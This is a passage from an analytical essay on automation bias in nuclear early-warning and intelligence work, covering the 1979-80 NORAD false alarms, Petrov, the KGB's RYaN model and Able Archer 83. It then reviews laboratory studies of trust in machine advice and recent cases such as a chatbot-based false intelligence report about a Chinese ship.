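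A bomber on the ground has only a few minutes to escape an attack by submarine-launched missiles. Starting its engines uses fuel and interrupts the crew's sleep, but the crew can turn them off again. If the warning is real and nobody acts, the country could lose its bombers. A commander who thinks a warning is 99 per cent likely to be false may therefore still be wise to start the engines. Hart and Goldwater called this precaution prudent, and stressed that senior civilian and military leaders would have had to take many more steps before any bomber left on an attack mission. They concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", since people had corrected the machine's mistake. Brown had similarly praised the system's design when writing about the November 1979 alarm, because it let human judgement override the computer.

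This is a strong defence of what Strategic Air Command did on 3 June, but a weaker one for 6 June, because its officers had seen the same fault three days earlier. NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command had also set up a permanent telephone line, called Voice Tell, so that people could overrule false computer warnings at once. The crews still started their engines. The command then stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the conference had closed, which Podvig also finds hard to justify. That delay was fairly harmless, since the crews had already shut down their engines and were only sitting in their aircraft. False numbers were also still arriving for most of that time.

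Even reversible steps risk mutual escalation, as a Soviet preliminary command would have in 1983. When reporters asked Pentagon officials in 1980 whether an American alert could set off such a chain reaction, an unnamed official could not assure them that it would not, and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

Sagan argued, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that officials were judging the system by outcomes that depended partly on luck. Had the false warnings coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis, officers might have been more nervous and launched bombers, or done worse. He also thought that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let officials avoid asking why the command system had been built so that small faults could spread through it. The June alarms are some evidence against his first point, because they came during the tension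 over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the response was, if anything, milder than in November. No fighters took off, and the president's aircraft stayed on the ground. But that tension was not a military confrontation, and there was no Soviet launch that night to confuse matters.

The false alarm of November 1979 was more convincing than those of June 1980. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* notes that the June displays showed a seemingly random number of missiles without a consistent pattern, whereas the November exercise data looked like a real attack. The officers in November lacked two of the three clues available in June and had to rely on the sensors, which had detected no missiles. They still found within a minute that the sensors contradicted the displays. This is the best evidence for the official side, because it shows that trained crews with direct access to the sensors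 could recognize a realistic false attack very quickly. Aircraft still took off, however, which is less reassuring.

Officers sometimes put judgement ahead of procedure. On 3 October 1979, the radar reported a launch "with high confidence" and predicted an impact 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started an emergency call to Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officers considered the call but did not make it. A single missile aimed at open sea made no sense as an attack, which is similar to Petrov's reasoning about five missiles.

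Podvig's claim that officers tend to follow the checklist describes June 1980 well, but it is therefore too strong as a general rule. It may be easier not to escalate than to stop a procedure that has already begun. The officers in October had to decide not to make a call, but on 3 June Strategic Air Command's crews had been in their aircraft for more than ten minutes before anyone at the Pentagon called a conference.

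Their careers may also have depended on speed. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, the Union of Concerned Scientists says warning crews have three or four minutes at most to decide whether a warning is genuine. It cites a report that crews in two American false alarms took eight minutes to sort through confusing data and were relieved of duty for it. It does not identify the alarms. If the report is accurate, officers had reason to expect punishment for stopping to think about contradictory evidence, and following the checklist would have been safer for their careers.

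Hart and Goldwater were themselves uneasy about checklists. They thought officers would need them under the extreme pressure of a real attack, but doubted that anyone could write one for every situation, and asked whether crews' training properly balanced checklists with "sound judgment". They had noticed an "air of confusion" after the officers decided that the data were false, and their main worry, the opposite of Podvig's, was that an enemy might insert false data to distract the crews just before a real attack.

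Podvig observes that officers who have learned to expect such a trick will find it harder to dismiss nonsense on a screen, because they may see it as a possible sign of attack. The assumption that the Soviet Union might strike at any minute shaped the checklists and, in his view, the officers' judgement. He concludes that keeping people in the decision "does not really guarantee anything". That goes too far for these cases, since people recognised both attacks as false and no bomber took off. But their judgement had little influence on the first steps, which followed almost automatically from the readout.

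### What NORAD changed

Brown was less confident in private than the official line suggests. He told Carter on 7 June that the alarms had further weakened his trust in the computer system and that he considered the situation "very serious". He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. He proposed strengthening what he called the human safeguards immediately and then repairing the machines.

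NORAD moved its warning work to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software. Engineers rewrote the test message so that it reported only the state of the line and carried no missile numbers. They added programs that compared each outgoing message with the data used to create it. They also gave NORAD a display of what it was sending to the other posts, and an alarm that went off whenever NORAD sent a message containing missile numbers. If the chip had failed again after these changes, NORAD's staff could have seen the same false numbers as the people telephoning them from the other posts.

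The change most directly relevant to automation bias was to Strategic Air Command's rule for alerting crews. Under most conditions, its duty officer could no longer alert them on NORAD's readout alone and first had to compare it with data coming straight from the sensors. According to Budura's paper, the new rule required either a report from NORAD that it had confidence in the warning or a direct detection by the sensors.

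NORAD also got the separate test centre that its superiors had once refused to pay for. Approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months went through in less than two months, and the centre began work on 29 September 1980. Congress's auditors at the GAO judged in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the centre should prevent another alarm like that of November 1979, and that the new message format and error checks should prevent a repeat of June 1980. They still thought the computers inadequate, and urged the government to release NORAD from a requirement to use the military's standard computer models. According to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), the system was still using incompatible computers in September 1985, and the central command post was waiting for an uninterruptible power supply.

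Hart and Goldwater expected further false alarms no matter what the engineers did. Bruce Blair found that the warning system kept failing after 1980, but that the failures no longer triggered alert measures.

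## The KGB's computer model of the risk of attack

Officers at Serpukhov-15 and in the American command posts had only minutes to judge an alarm. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, had a computer that rated Soviet strength relative to American strength once a month. The KGB treated a low score as a warning that the United States might launch a surprise attack.

The main account of the model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent body that advised the president on foreign intelligence (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, *Records on Soviet War Scare Report*). The Board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The National Security Archive (2015) obtained the report's release after a 12-year fight. Censors have removed the identities of the people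 who described the model, so outsiders cannot judge how well those people knew it.

### A score out of 100

The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s and began running it in 1979. The agency had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the strategic balance had become too complicated to assess without a computer model. The Advisory Board calls the model VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Most historians leave out "surprise" and write RYaN, a name that also covers the intelligence operation the KGB later built around the model.

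Military and economic specialists built the model on a database of 40,000 weighted elements. The Board did not know what the elements were, but had heard that they reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour pool, natural resources and currency reserves.

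The model fixed the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it.

| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The result by 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior; the KGB and the military would tell the leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security |

Some KGB officers had expected technical progress to raise the score, but by 1984 it was only five points above the critical threshold.

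The result must have depended heavily on the weights. Suppose the Soviet Union had scored 60 for military power and 30 for its economy. Equal weights would give 45, counting the economy twice as heavily would give 40, and counting military power twice as heavily would give 50. Changing the weights alone could therefore have moved the country's score to the threshold or well above it.

The model also measured strength, not intentions. Its analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority, and nothing in the database could test that assumption. The United States had not attacked in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Andropov, who ran the KGB until 1982, did not always accept the assumption. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles quotes him telling the East German security chief in July 1981 that the United States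 was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Andropov thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to win without fighting.

The slower pace did not make the model's score easier to check. Petrov could find out whether the missiles were real by waiting half an hour, but even a year of events would not show that a score of 45 was wrong.

### What the leaders did with the number

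The Advisory Board found no evidence that the KGB had tied the model to military plans or that the Politburo drew up contingency plans from its results. The Board could not tell how much the score influenced the leaders. Its report includes a claim, from a source whose name the censors removed, that the Soviet Union would attack first within weeks of its score falling below 40. Because the Board found no plan that used this threshold, the claim looks more like one person's expectation than a policy.

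The Board still thought the leaders might have believed the score. Almost all of them had trained as engineers, and the Board suspected that a seemingly scientific measure of a confusing balance would appeal to them. Accepting the score in place of other evidence about American intentions would have been automation bias. But the Board was guessing from the leaders' education and had no record of anyone in the Politburo discussing a score.

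American intelligence agencies were similarly cautious. In a secret 1988 estimate, they said only that the model's results were possibly a factor in the KGB's sense of urgency.

The score may also have been partly right. The Board cites American simulations which suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. This shortfall is less alarming given Podvig's evidence that Soviet planners would have settled for far less in retaliation. Even if the Soviet Union was vulnerable, that did not mean anyone intended to attack it.

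The best evidence that the model's score did not drive policy comes from 1984. By the middle of that year, KGB officers in London and Moscow sensed that headquarters was asking for signs of an attack mostly out of habit. In January 1985, an officer from London raised the subject with a senior colleague in Moscow, who replied with "a strong Russian expletive." Unless the score had recovered by then, the fear of an attack was fading while the score was close to its danger level.

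### Blood donors and full car parks

In 1981 the KGB made looking for signs of a surprise attack its top priority in collecting intelligence. Andropov ordered a special institute to prepare instructions for officers abroad by November, although its staff asked for more time. Some officers later thought the haste had produced badly conceived requirements. In a 1997 monograph for the CIA, Benjamin Fischer traces part of the urgency to memories of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941.

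Some of the signs were sensible, such as troops receiving protective suits or crews servicing nuclear missiles more often. Others also happen in peacetime. Miles lists unusually full car parks at government buildings, officials abruptly leaving dinners, blood drives, museums removing their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock. The KGB also wanted to know about movements of fine jewellery and rare paintings. Such signs mean little unless the analyst knows how often they occur in an ordinary month.

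In February 1983, according to the Advisory Board, headquarters ordered its posts in NATO countries to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing new. Much of what the Board knew about the results came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British and defected in 1985. None of the political officers in London who worked on these reports believed an attack was close. Two of them complained to the head of the post that Moscow was mistaken, and suspected that their own alarmist reports had contributed to the mistake.

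KGB officers at the post kept sending reports. In March 1984 the post took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to the BBC. The post also reported a local appeal for blood donors, because blood drives were on the list of warning signs, and headquarters praised the report as especially interesting.

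KGB reports normally did not identify their specific sources, so a reader in Moscow might not have known that a warning came from a newspaper. The Board describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which anxious leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more anxious. The CIA monograph adds that the KGB abandoned proper tradecraft in this work and relied heavily on East German intelligence. Reports from several services could look like independent confirmation even though the services were all responding to the same request from Moscow.

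Most of this was ordinary distortion of intelligence rather than excessive trust in a machine. Under orders, the officers in London sent reports they did not believe, much as an officer at Serpukhov-15 might have confirmed an alarm he privately doubted. The staff in Moscow who admired the blood-donor report saw in it what they already expected, and could have made the same mistake with paper files.

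The computer's part in the cycle is less clear. The Board writes that even such trivial items entered the database, but it does not say that they changed the score. An appeal for blood donors could hardly have had much effect on a comparison of budgets, labour and weapons. It was more probably the cables themselves that alarmed people. The computer may have made matters worse by encouraging the KGB to collect signs as separate items of data, without the context that would have made them look harmless.

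### Whether the computer was working in 1983

Miles argues that RYaN could not have frightened anyone into war in 1983 because it was still a research project. The KGB ran it from a research institute rather than an operational directorate. The Soviet Union and its allies did not settle the final list of 292 indicators until 1986. In October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken".

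This is hard to reconcile with a model that had been running since 1979 and producing monthly results for the Politburo. Two systems may have shared one name. The Board's sources describe a comparison of national strength based largely on planning data, while most of Miles's documents concern a computerised list of warning signs. The first could have been running while the second was unfinished. If there was only one system, the Board's sources probably exaggerated its progress.

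Miles also found plenty of distrust of RYaN. East German intelligence thought that computers had failed too often in such work to take the system's successes at face value. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, called RYaN a "burdensome waste of time" in his memoirs. In 1985 Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official in Moscow, observed that American computers often mistook geese or forest fires for Soviet attacks, and argued that the Soviet government should be just as sceptical of a system built by its own scientists. These sceptics were not the leaders who received the scores, but their doubts show that automation bias was far from universal on the Soviet side.

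### The dispute over Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO staffs held Able Archer, their annual exercise in authorising the use of nuclear weapons. That year they tested new procedures and simulated each stage of alert, whereas in earlier exercises the forces had been on general alert throughout.

The Advisory Board describes an unprecedented Soviet reaction. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Commanders grounded all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The Soviets flew more than 36 of these missions. On 8 or 9 November the KGB asked its posts in Western Europe to look for signs of an attack. The Board had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried but found the depth of their worry hard to gauge, and American intelligence had detected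 no large-scale preparations for war.

American analysts had earlier reached the opposite conclusion. In a December 1983 paper, published by the National Security Archive, the CIA judged that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'" and did not expect a military confrontation soon. Two national estimates in 1984 contained the same judgement. The Board thought these judgements far too confident. It argued that even if propaganda was the more likely explanation, analysts should have weighed the danger of dismissing a real fear.

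The Board was also struck by the role of luck. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the Soviet alert during the exercise and recommended that American forces not raise their own readiness in response. He did not know how frightened the Soviets might be, and the Board called his choice "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Soviet officers could have mistaken an American alert for the attack they had orders to watch for.

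Other writers have gone further than the Board. Kaplan (2021), in *Apocalypse Averted*, concludes from documents the State Department released that the superpowers came closer to nuclear war than historians had known.

Miles thinks this never happened. He traces most of the case for a near-disaster to Gordievsky, who told the story in several books. Nobody has found the telegram that Gordievsky remembered. None of the documents he smuggled out links RYaN to Able Archer, and in a later interview he said the exercise was "not a cause of urgent concern".

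Documents from Eastern Europe support Miles's argument. An East German military briefing, written before the exercise, described its script accurately and noted that the nuclear scenario did not reflect NATO's real view of the world. A spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. A Soviet general recalled that his side monitored NATO's nuclear communications and expected to recognise a real order to fire. The Politburo's next two meetings were mostly about domestic matters, although it had held an emergency session after the Korean airliner was shot down.

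Some of his other arguments are weaker. He writes that the General Staff immediately accepted Petrov's judgment that the September alarm was false, which would be odd if its officers expected an attack, but Soviet witnesses disagree on whether the alarm ever reached them. He also says the November alert ended on the 9th, just as the exercise turned nuclear and a disguised attack would have been most likely. The Board says the flight ban ended on the 10th and the alert on about the 11th. If the Board is right, Soviet forces stayed ready through much of the dangerous period.

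Miles also relies on officials who had reasons to deny having panicked. Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior general, said in 1991 that nobody had considered war imminent and that Gordievsky had invented his story to improve his standing in the West. But the Board cites a 1984 report in which Akhromeyev called war "imminent". Soviet documents that the National Security Archive published in 2018 also include Politburo-level warnings about NATO's exercises that autumn.

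The evidence fits a nervous military taking precautions better than a leadership about to strike first, and there is very little sign that the computer played a part in either. The Board's main link between RYaN and the exercise is the November telegram, a request for officers to look for signs of an attack. Nobody has produced evidence that a score changed that week or that a leader acted on one.

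## What experiments show about people and machine advice

In only a few documented cases from the Cold War did officers have to choose between a computer and other evidence. Psychologists can repeat that choice hundreds of times in experiments and count the answers. Most of their subjects have been students, pilots and doctors, who accepted wrong machine reports far more often than we would expect from the record of the warning centres.

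### Students with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a screen loosely modelled on a cockpit. The students had to follow a moving target while watching gauges that sometimes required a response. Half had only the gauges, while the other half also had a computer aid that told them when to respond. The researchers explained that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

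When the aid failed to report a real event, students using it responded only 59 per cent of the time, while students working without an aid responded to 97 per cent of the same events. Missing an event in this way is an omission error. Students also made commission errors, in which they followed the aid even though the gauges contradicted it. They did this about 65 per cent of the time when the aid wrongly called for a response.

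The students knew the gauges were infallible, so they had no good reason to trust the aid over them. Petrov's choice was less clear, because his visual operators could have missed a faint plume. On the other hand, the students had little reason to care whether they were right, and they were busy with a second task.

### Pilots and the engine that was not on fire

Professional pilots did no better. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, tested 25 airline pilots in a flight simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The automation failed several times without an alert, for example by not loading a new altitude or heading that the pilot had entered. Each failure was visible on the displays, but the pilots missed about 55 per cent of them.

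The pilots also received a false message that an engine was on fire. The engine's instruments were normal, and the other signs of a real fire were missing. All 21 pilots who reached this event shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire, pilots had said that such a message would not be enough by itself to diagnose a fire.

About two thirds of the participants later remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire, though there had been none. The researchers called these "phantom memories". Cold War testimony could contain similar errors. An officer who had confirmed a false alarm might have sincerely told an inquiry that he had seen a plume on the monitor.

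A pilot might reasonably act on a doubtful warning, because ignoring a real fire can destroy an aircraft, while an airliner can usually fly on with one engine shut down. Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines in June 1980 for a similar reason. But caution alone would not explain the phantom memories, which suggest that many of the pilots believed the message.

### Accountability and a second pair of eyes

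In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students that they would have to justify their performance to the experimenters. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Accountability for something narrower, such as response speed, did not have this effect.

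The researchers also found that omission errors came mainly from lapses of attention. Some people made commission errors because they did not take the other information into account, and some because they believed that the aid's judgement was better than their own. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, also found this misplaced faith in a simulated control room, where some people followed the aid's wrong diagnosis even after calling up all the data they needed to refute it.

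Telling the airline pilots that they would be held accountable did not reduce their errors, perhaps because they already felt as accountable as an experimenter could make them. Pilots who said they felt personally responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may just be more likely to say so.

Adding a second crew member did little to reduce automation bias. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues compared students working alone with students in pairs, and found that pairs were just as likely to miss what the aid missed (omission errors) and to follow it when it was wrong (commission errors). Mosier and colleagues found much the same in 2001 with two-person crews of professional pilots. Warning students about automation bias beforehand reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

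The two members of each pair looked at the same displays, so these results give good reason to doubt that adding people helps when they all share one readout. The results are much less informative about adding people who have evidence of their own. In the warning centres, where dozens of people were on duty, crews could compare the readout with the visual operators' picture or with signals straight from the sensors.

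### Why a reliable machine's failures are harder to catch

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had 24 students supervise an automated engine monitor while doing two other tasks by hand. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some students and alternated between high and low for others. Students in the first group noticed only about a third of the automation's failures, while those in the second noticed about four fifths. When students only had to watch the engine display, they missed hardly any failures.

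In this experiment, constant reliability made people careless, whether it was high or low. Students whose automation was consistently less reliable were about as bad at catching its failures as those whose automation was consistently more reliable. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems*, tested more reliable automation and found that monitoring did get worse as reliability and trust rose. A person who has checked a machine fifty times and found it right every time learns that checking is wasted effort and stops, and may then miss the next failure.

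The pattern also seems to hold outside the laboratory. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) draws on evidence from aviation, medicine and the nuclear industry to argue that experts who work with highly accurate systems check less for themselves, consider fewer explanations, and become less likely to notice when the automation fails.

A more reliable machine is usually safer, even if its operators become less vigilant. Suppose one alarm in a hundred is false and officers catch 90 per cent of the false ones, so that one alarm in a thousand deceives them. If engineers cut false alarms to one in a thousand, and the officers relax so much that they catch only half, one alarm in 2,000 deceives them, which is still an improvement. But if the officers had been catching 99 per cent of the false alarms, only one alarm in 10,000 would have deceived them before the change, and the more reliable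 machine would deceive them five times as often. Podvig's suspicion that the respected American system might be the more dangerous one would therefore be right only if the crew had been extremely good at catching errors before it came to trust the machine.

### If Petrov had trusted Oko

Petrov's doubts about the new system were one of several reasons he gave for disbelieving its warning. Some of the others would have applied even if Oko had been in service for ten years without a serious false alarm. Five missiles would still have been a strange way to start a nuclear war, and the visual operators would still have seen nothing. Unlike the students, he would not have skipped the checks, because testing the equipment and asking the visual operators were part of the crew's routine.

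After considering everything he could see, he put the odds of a real attack at about even. If he had thought Oko only a tenth as likely to raise such an alarm by mistake, and had judged everything else the same way, the odds would have been ten to one in favor of a real attack. An officer who reported an attack at those odds would have been wrong, but his error would have come from reasoning correctly from the system's good record, not from automation bias.

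If Oko had been a more mature system, Petrov would probably have hesitated, but he would have been much less likely to call the alarm false. Its immaturity may have kept him from reporting the alarm as real.

A warning system's good record is also a poor guide to how it will perform in unusual conditions. Horowitz and colleagues note that systems built on hand-written rules can only follow those rules, and often perform badly in situations their designers did not foresee. The alignment of sun, cloud and satellite in Petrov's case was one such situation. Years of correct detections in ordinary light would have given him very little evidence of how the program would handle it, though he would have had no obvious way of knowing that.

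Seeing a machine fail during training may make people more careful with it, as a bad record would. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the computer make mistakes during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who were only told that it could fail, but the extra checking did not keep all of them from following a wrong diagnosis. Petrov had accidentally received something like this training through his usual job, which was working on the system's programs.

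### When false alarms teach people to ignore true ones

The opposite error, ignoring genuine warnings, is at least as well documented. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students work on a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were genuine. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to that percentage. When a quarter of the alarms were genuine, these students answered about a quarter of all alarms, and because they could not tell which were genuine, they ignored most of the genuine ones too.

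This habit would be disastrous in missile warning. In the earlier example of a very good system, about one peacetime alarm in a hundred would be genuine. A crew that responded to alarms at that rate would dismiss 99 of every 100 real attacks.

False alarms and missed events damage trust in different ways. Psychologists use "compliance" for acting when an alarm sounds and "reliance" for relaxing while it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that false alarms reduced both, although one would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and missed events to reduce reliance. This may be because people notice false alarms more and come to think the whole system is poor. If so, a sensitive detector that gives more false alarms will make a warning centre's crew doubt the alarms and also keep rechecking a quiet screen.

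Professionals who have other information seem less prone to ignoring warnings after false alarms. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, studied recordings from five American control centres, where nearly half of the alerts about aircraft on converging paths were false. Controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones. They could see the aircraft on their radar, and had often dealt with a conflict before the alert sounded. NORAD's crews were in a similar position during their thousands of routine conferences, when they looked at each detection and decided what it was.

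However, every alarm of an attack on the United States was false, so the crews had no true ones to learn from. Harold Brown reasonably feared in 1980 that officers might come to ignore a real warning, but the record cannot show whether they would have.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it rarely appears. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in a hundred did. A visual operator who had hardly ever seen a launch would therefore have been a weak check on the computer, but American tests and space launches had given the operators at Serpukhov-15 regular practice.

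### Nine thousand people and an unidentified aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question using a task closer to national security. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from either a human analyst or an artificial intelligence system, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied how well tested and how confident the adviser was said to be.

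How people used the machine's advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Those who knew least were slightly averse to the advice. People with a little knowledge were the most inclined to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty, self-confidence and the description of the adviser also affected how people used the advice.

Petrov fits the high-knowledge end of this curve, since he knew the programs well enough to guess how they might fail. A regular duty officer, who had taken a course on the system and seen it work, might have been nearer the dangerous middle. That would support Petrov's belief that his colleagues would have accepted the alarm, but the reason would be their knowledge of the system rather than the contrast he drew between civilians and soldiers. The support is weak because Horowitz and Kahn could not assign knowledge at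 random, so something else about the knowledgeable participants may explain their behaviour, and because no participant put their country at risk by misidentifying an aircraft.

### Doctors and chatbots

Medicine has supplied much of the recent evidence on experts, because researchers can check a diagnosis against a known answer. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced were correct only about 20 per cent of the time and the very experienced about 45 per cent.

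Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how errors in a chatbot's advice affected 44 doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group saw only sound recommendations. The other group saw recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73 per cent. Since the errors affected only half the cases, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the overall difference.

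The effort of disagreeing also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a data-labelling task with AI suggestions. Having to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong made people accept more wrong suggestions, though this took far less effort than disagreeing with the computer at Serpukhov-15. People who were sceptical of AI to begin with caught more errors than those who liked it.

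These experiments largely repeat the older results with newer machines. People still follow wrong advice when they have the means to refute it, and training still reduces the problem without removing it. Chatbots may make wrong advice harder to catch. The students and pilots of the 1990s could compare an alert with a gauge, but a chatbot answers in fluent prose, often with reasons, and the reader may have nothing to check it against. However, none of the subjects was a soldier on watch, and GPT-4o is several generations behind the systems of late 2026.

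### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that falsely described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relates the accounts of CNN's four anonymous sources.

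An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on public information and intercepted signals, and got wrong what the ship was carrying. The analyst went back to AI to write up this answer in the usual format of an intelligence report, which one source said had "almost started a war". Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation.

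*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes this as what looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That is probably a fair description of the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it against the manifest. But it is unclear exactly what the analyst asked, or whether the manifest would have exposed the mistake. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying.

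The officers who ordered the interception, by contrast, received what looked like an ordinary analyst's report and may not have known that a machine had any part in it. In believing the report, they were showing normal trust in a colleague. The second use of AI did more lasting damage because it removed the signs that might have made a reader suspicious. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford, told Keating that poor analysts have always failed to ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier for them to be confident, while also making the source much harder to see.

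The KGB's London officers produced the same effect without a computer in 1984, when they sent newspaper stories to Moscow as secret cables. The closest American precedent is the exercise data of November 1979, but officers then could immediately check their displays against the sensors. Nobody who received the report on the Chinese ship had such a quick way to check it, and the aircraft took off before anyone checked the original evidence.

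### When the facts are right

People can make bad decisions even when a readout is accurate. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, starts from what the risk psychologist Paul Slovic calls psychic numbing. People's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims, so a million deaths can register as just a figure. People then focus on an immediate aim, such as saving their own troops, and neglect consequences that are larger but harder to picture.

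In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 Americans read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner, with no further American deaths. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it to continuing the war. Among those told it would kill 2 million, support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6 per cent.

Participants later saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, so people could take the number of deaths into account when they had a comparison. But support for using one of the two weapons rose to 40 per cent, because the smaller strike now looked moderate. The order of the questions may have contributed to this.

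All these people had correct casualty figures. Slovic and Lin conclude that improving the accuracy of the information AI provides to a leader will not ensure that the leader gives the suffering its proper weight. They also expect AI to deliver warnings and interpretations faster than anyone can absorb them. In one of their examples, an AI system correctly detects moving missile launchers, and a worried official takes the movement for preparation for an attack. This is not automation bias, because the detection is correct and the official does not defer to the system, and a more reliable sensor would not prevent the misreading.

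The argument applies more to leaders than to duty officers. Petrov had to judge whether missiles were in the air, mostly by asking whether the attack made sense and whether the evidence agreed. Horror at the number of possible dead could have pushed him either way, since people would have died on both sides. The leaders above him would have faced the choice that the survey imitates. Survey answers from the public are only a rough guide to what those leaders would have done, but there is no obvious reason to think that high office makes people less prone to numbness.

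### From the laboratory to the bunker

In the known false alarms, warning crews did not behave like the pilots in the simulator, who would have believed every attack on their screens. American officers recognized the November 1979 attack as false within a minute and those of June 1980 almost at once, and Petrov called his alarm false within minutes. The public record probably leaves out some failures, but the difference is too large for missing cases to explain fully.

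Much of the difference between warning crews and the people in these experiments comes from the work they were doing. The students in the complacency experiment missed failures when they had other tasks, but missed hardly any when watching was their only job, as it was for a warning crew. The pilots had an aircraft to fly and little time to think. A warning crew had a few minutes, which is short for a decision about nuclear war but long enough to telephone someone with different data. Crews also knew what an attack ought to look like, so a report of only five missiles, or a missile count in which twos appeared at random, struck them as odd.

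Training and high stakes are weaker protection than they seem. The pilots and radiologists were highly trained. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel in Gaza, who were making real decisions about killing people, often acted as a "rubber stamp" for an AI targeting system called Lavender, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. However, the person approving a target did not have to suffer the consequences of a mistake, while a duty officer who wrongly confirmed an attack might have died in the war that followed. Fear of that kind probably makes people examine the evidence more carefully, but it does not help them judge whether wrongly confirming an attack would be worse than wrongly dismissing one.

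Laboratory findings apply least where rules require people to trust the machine. In nearly all these experiments, people were free to reject the machine's advice, so psychologists can call their obedience a bias. An officer under a strict readout rule has no such freedom. The experiments are still relevant to the rules. The students who were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Accountability for speed, which a command imposes when it relieves crews of duty for taking eight minutes to assess confusing data, did not reduce errors.

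## How much reliance on readouts added to the risk

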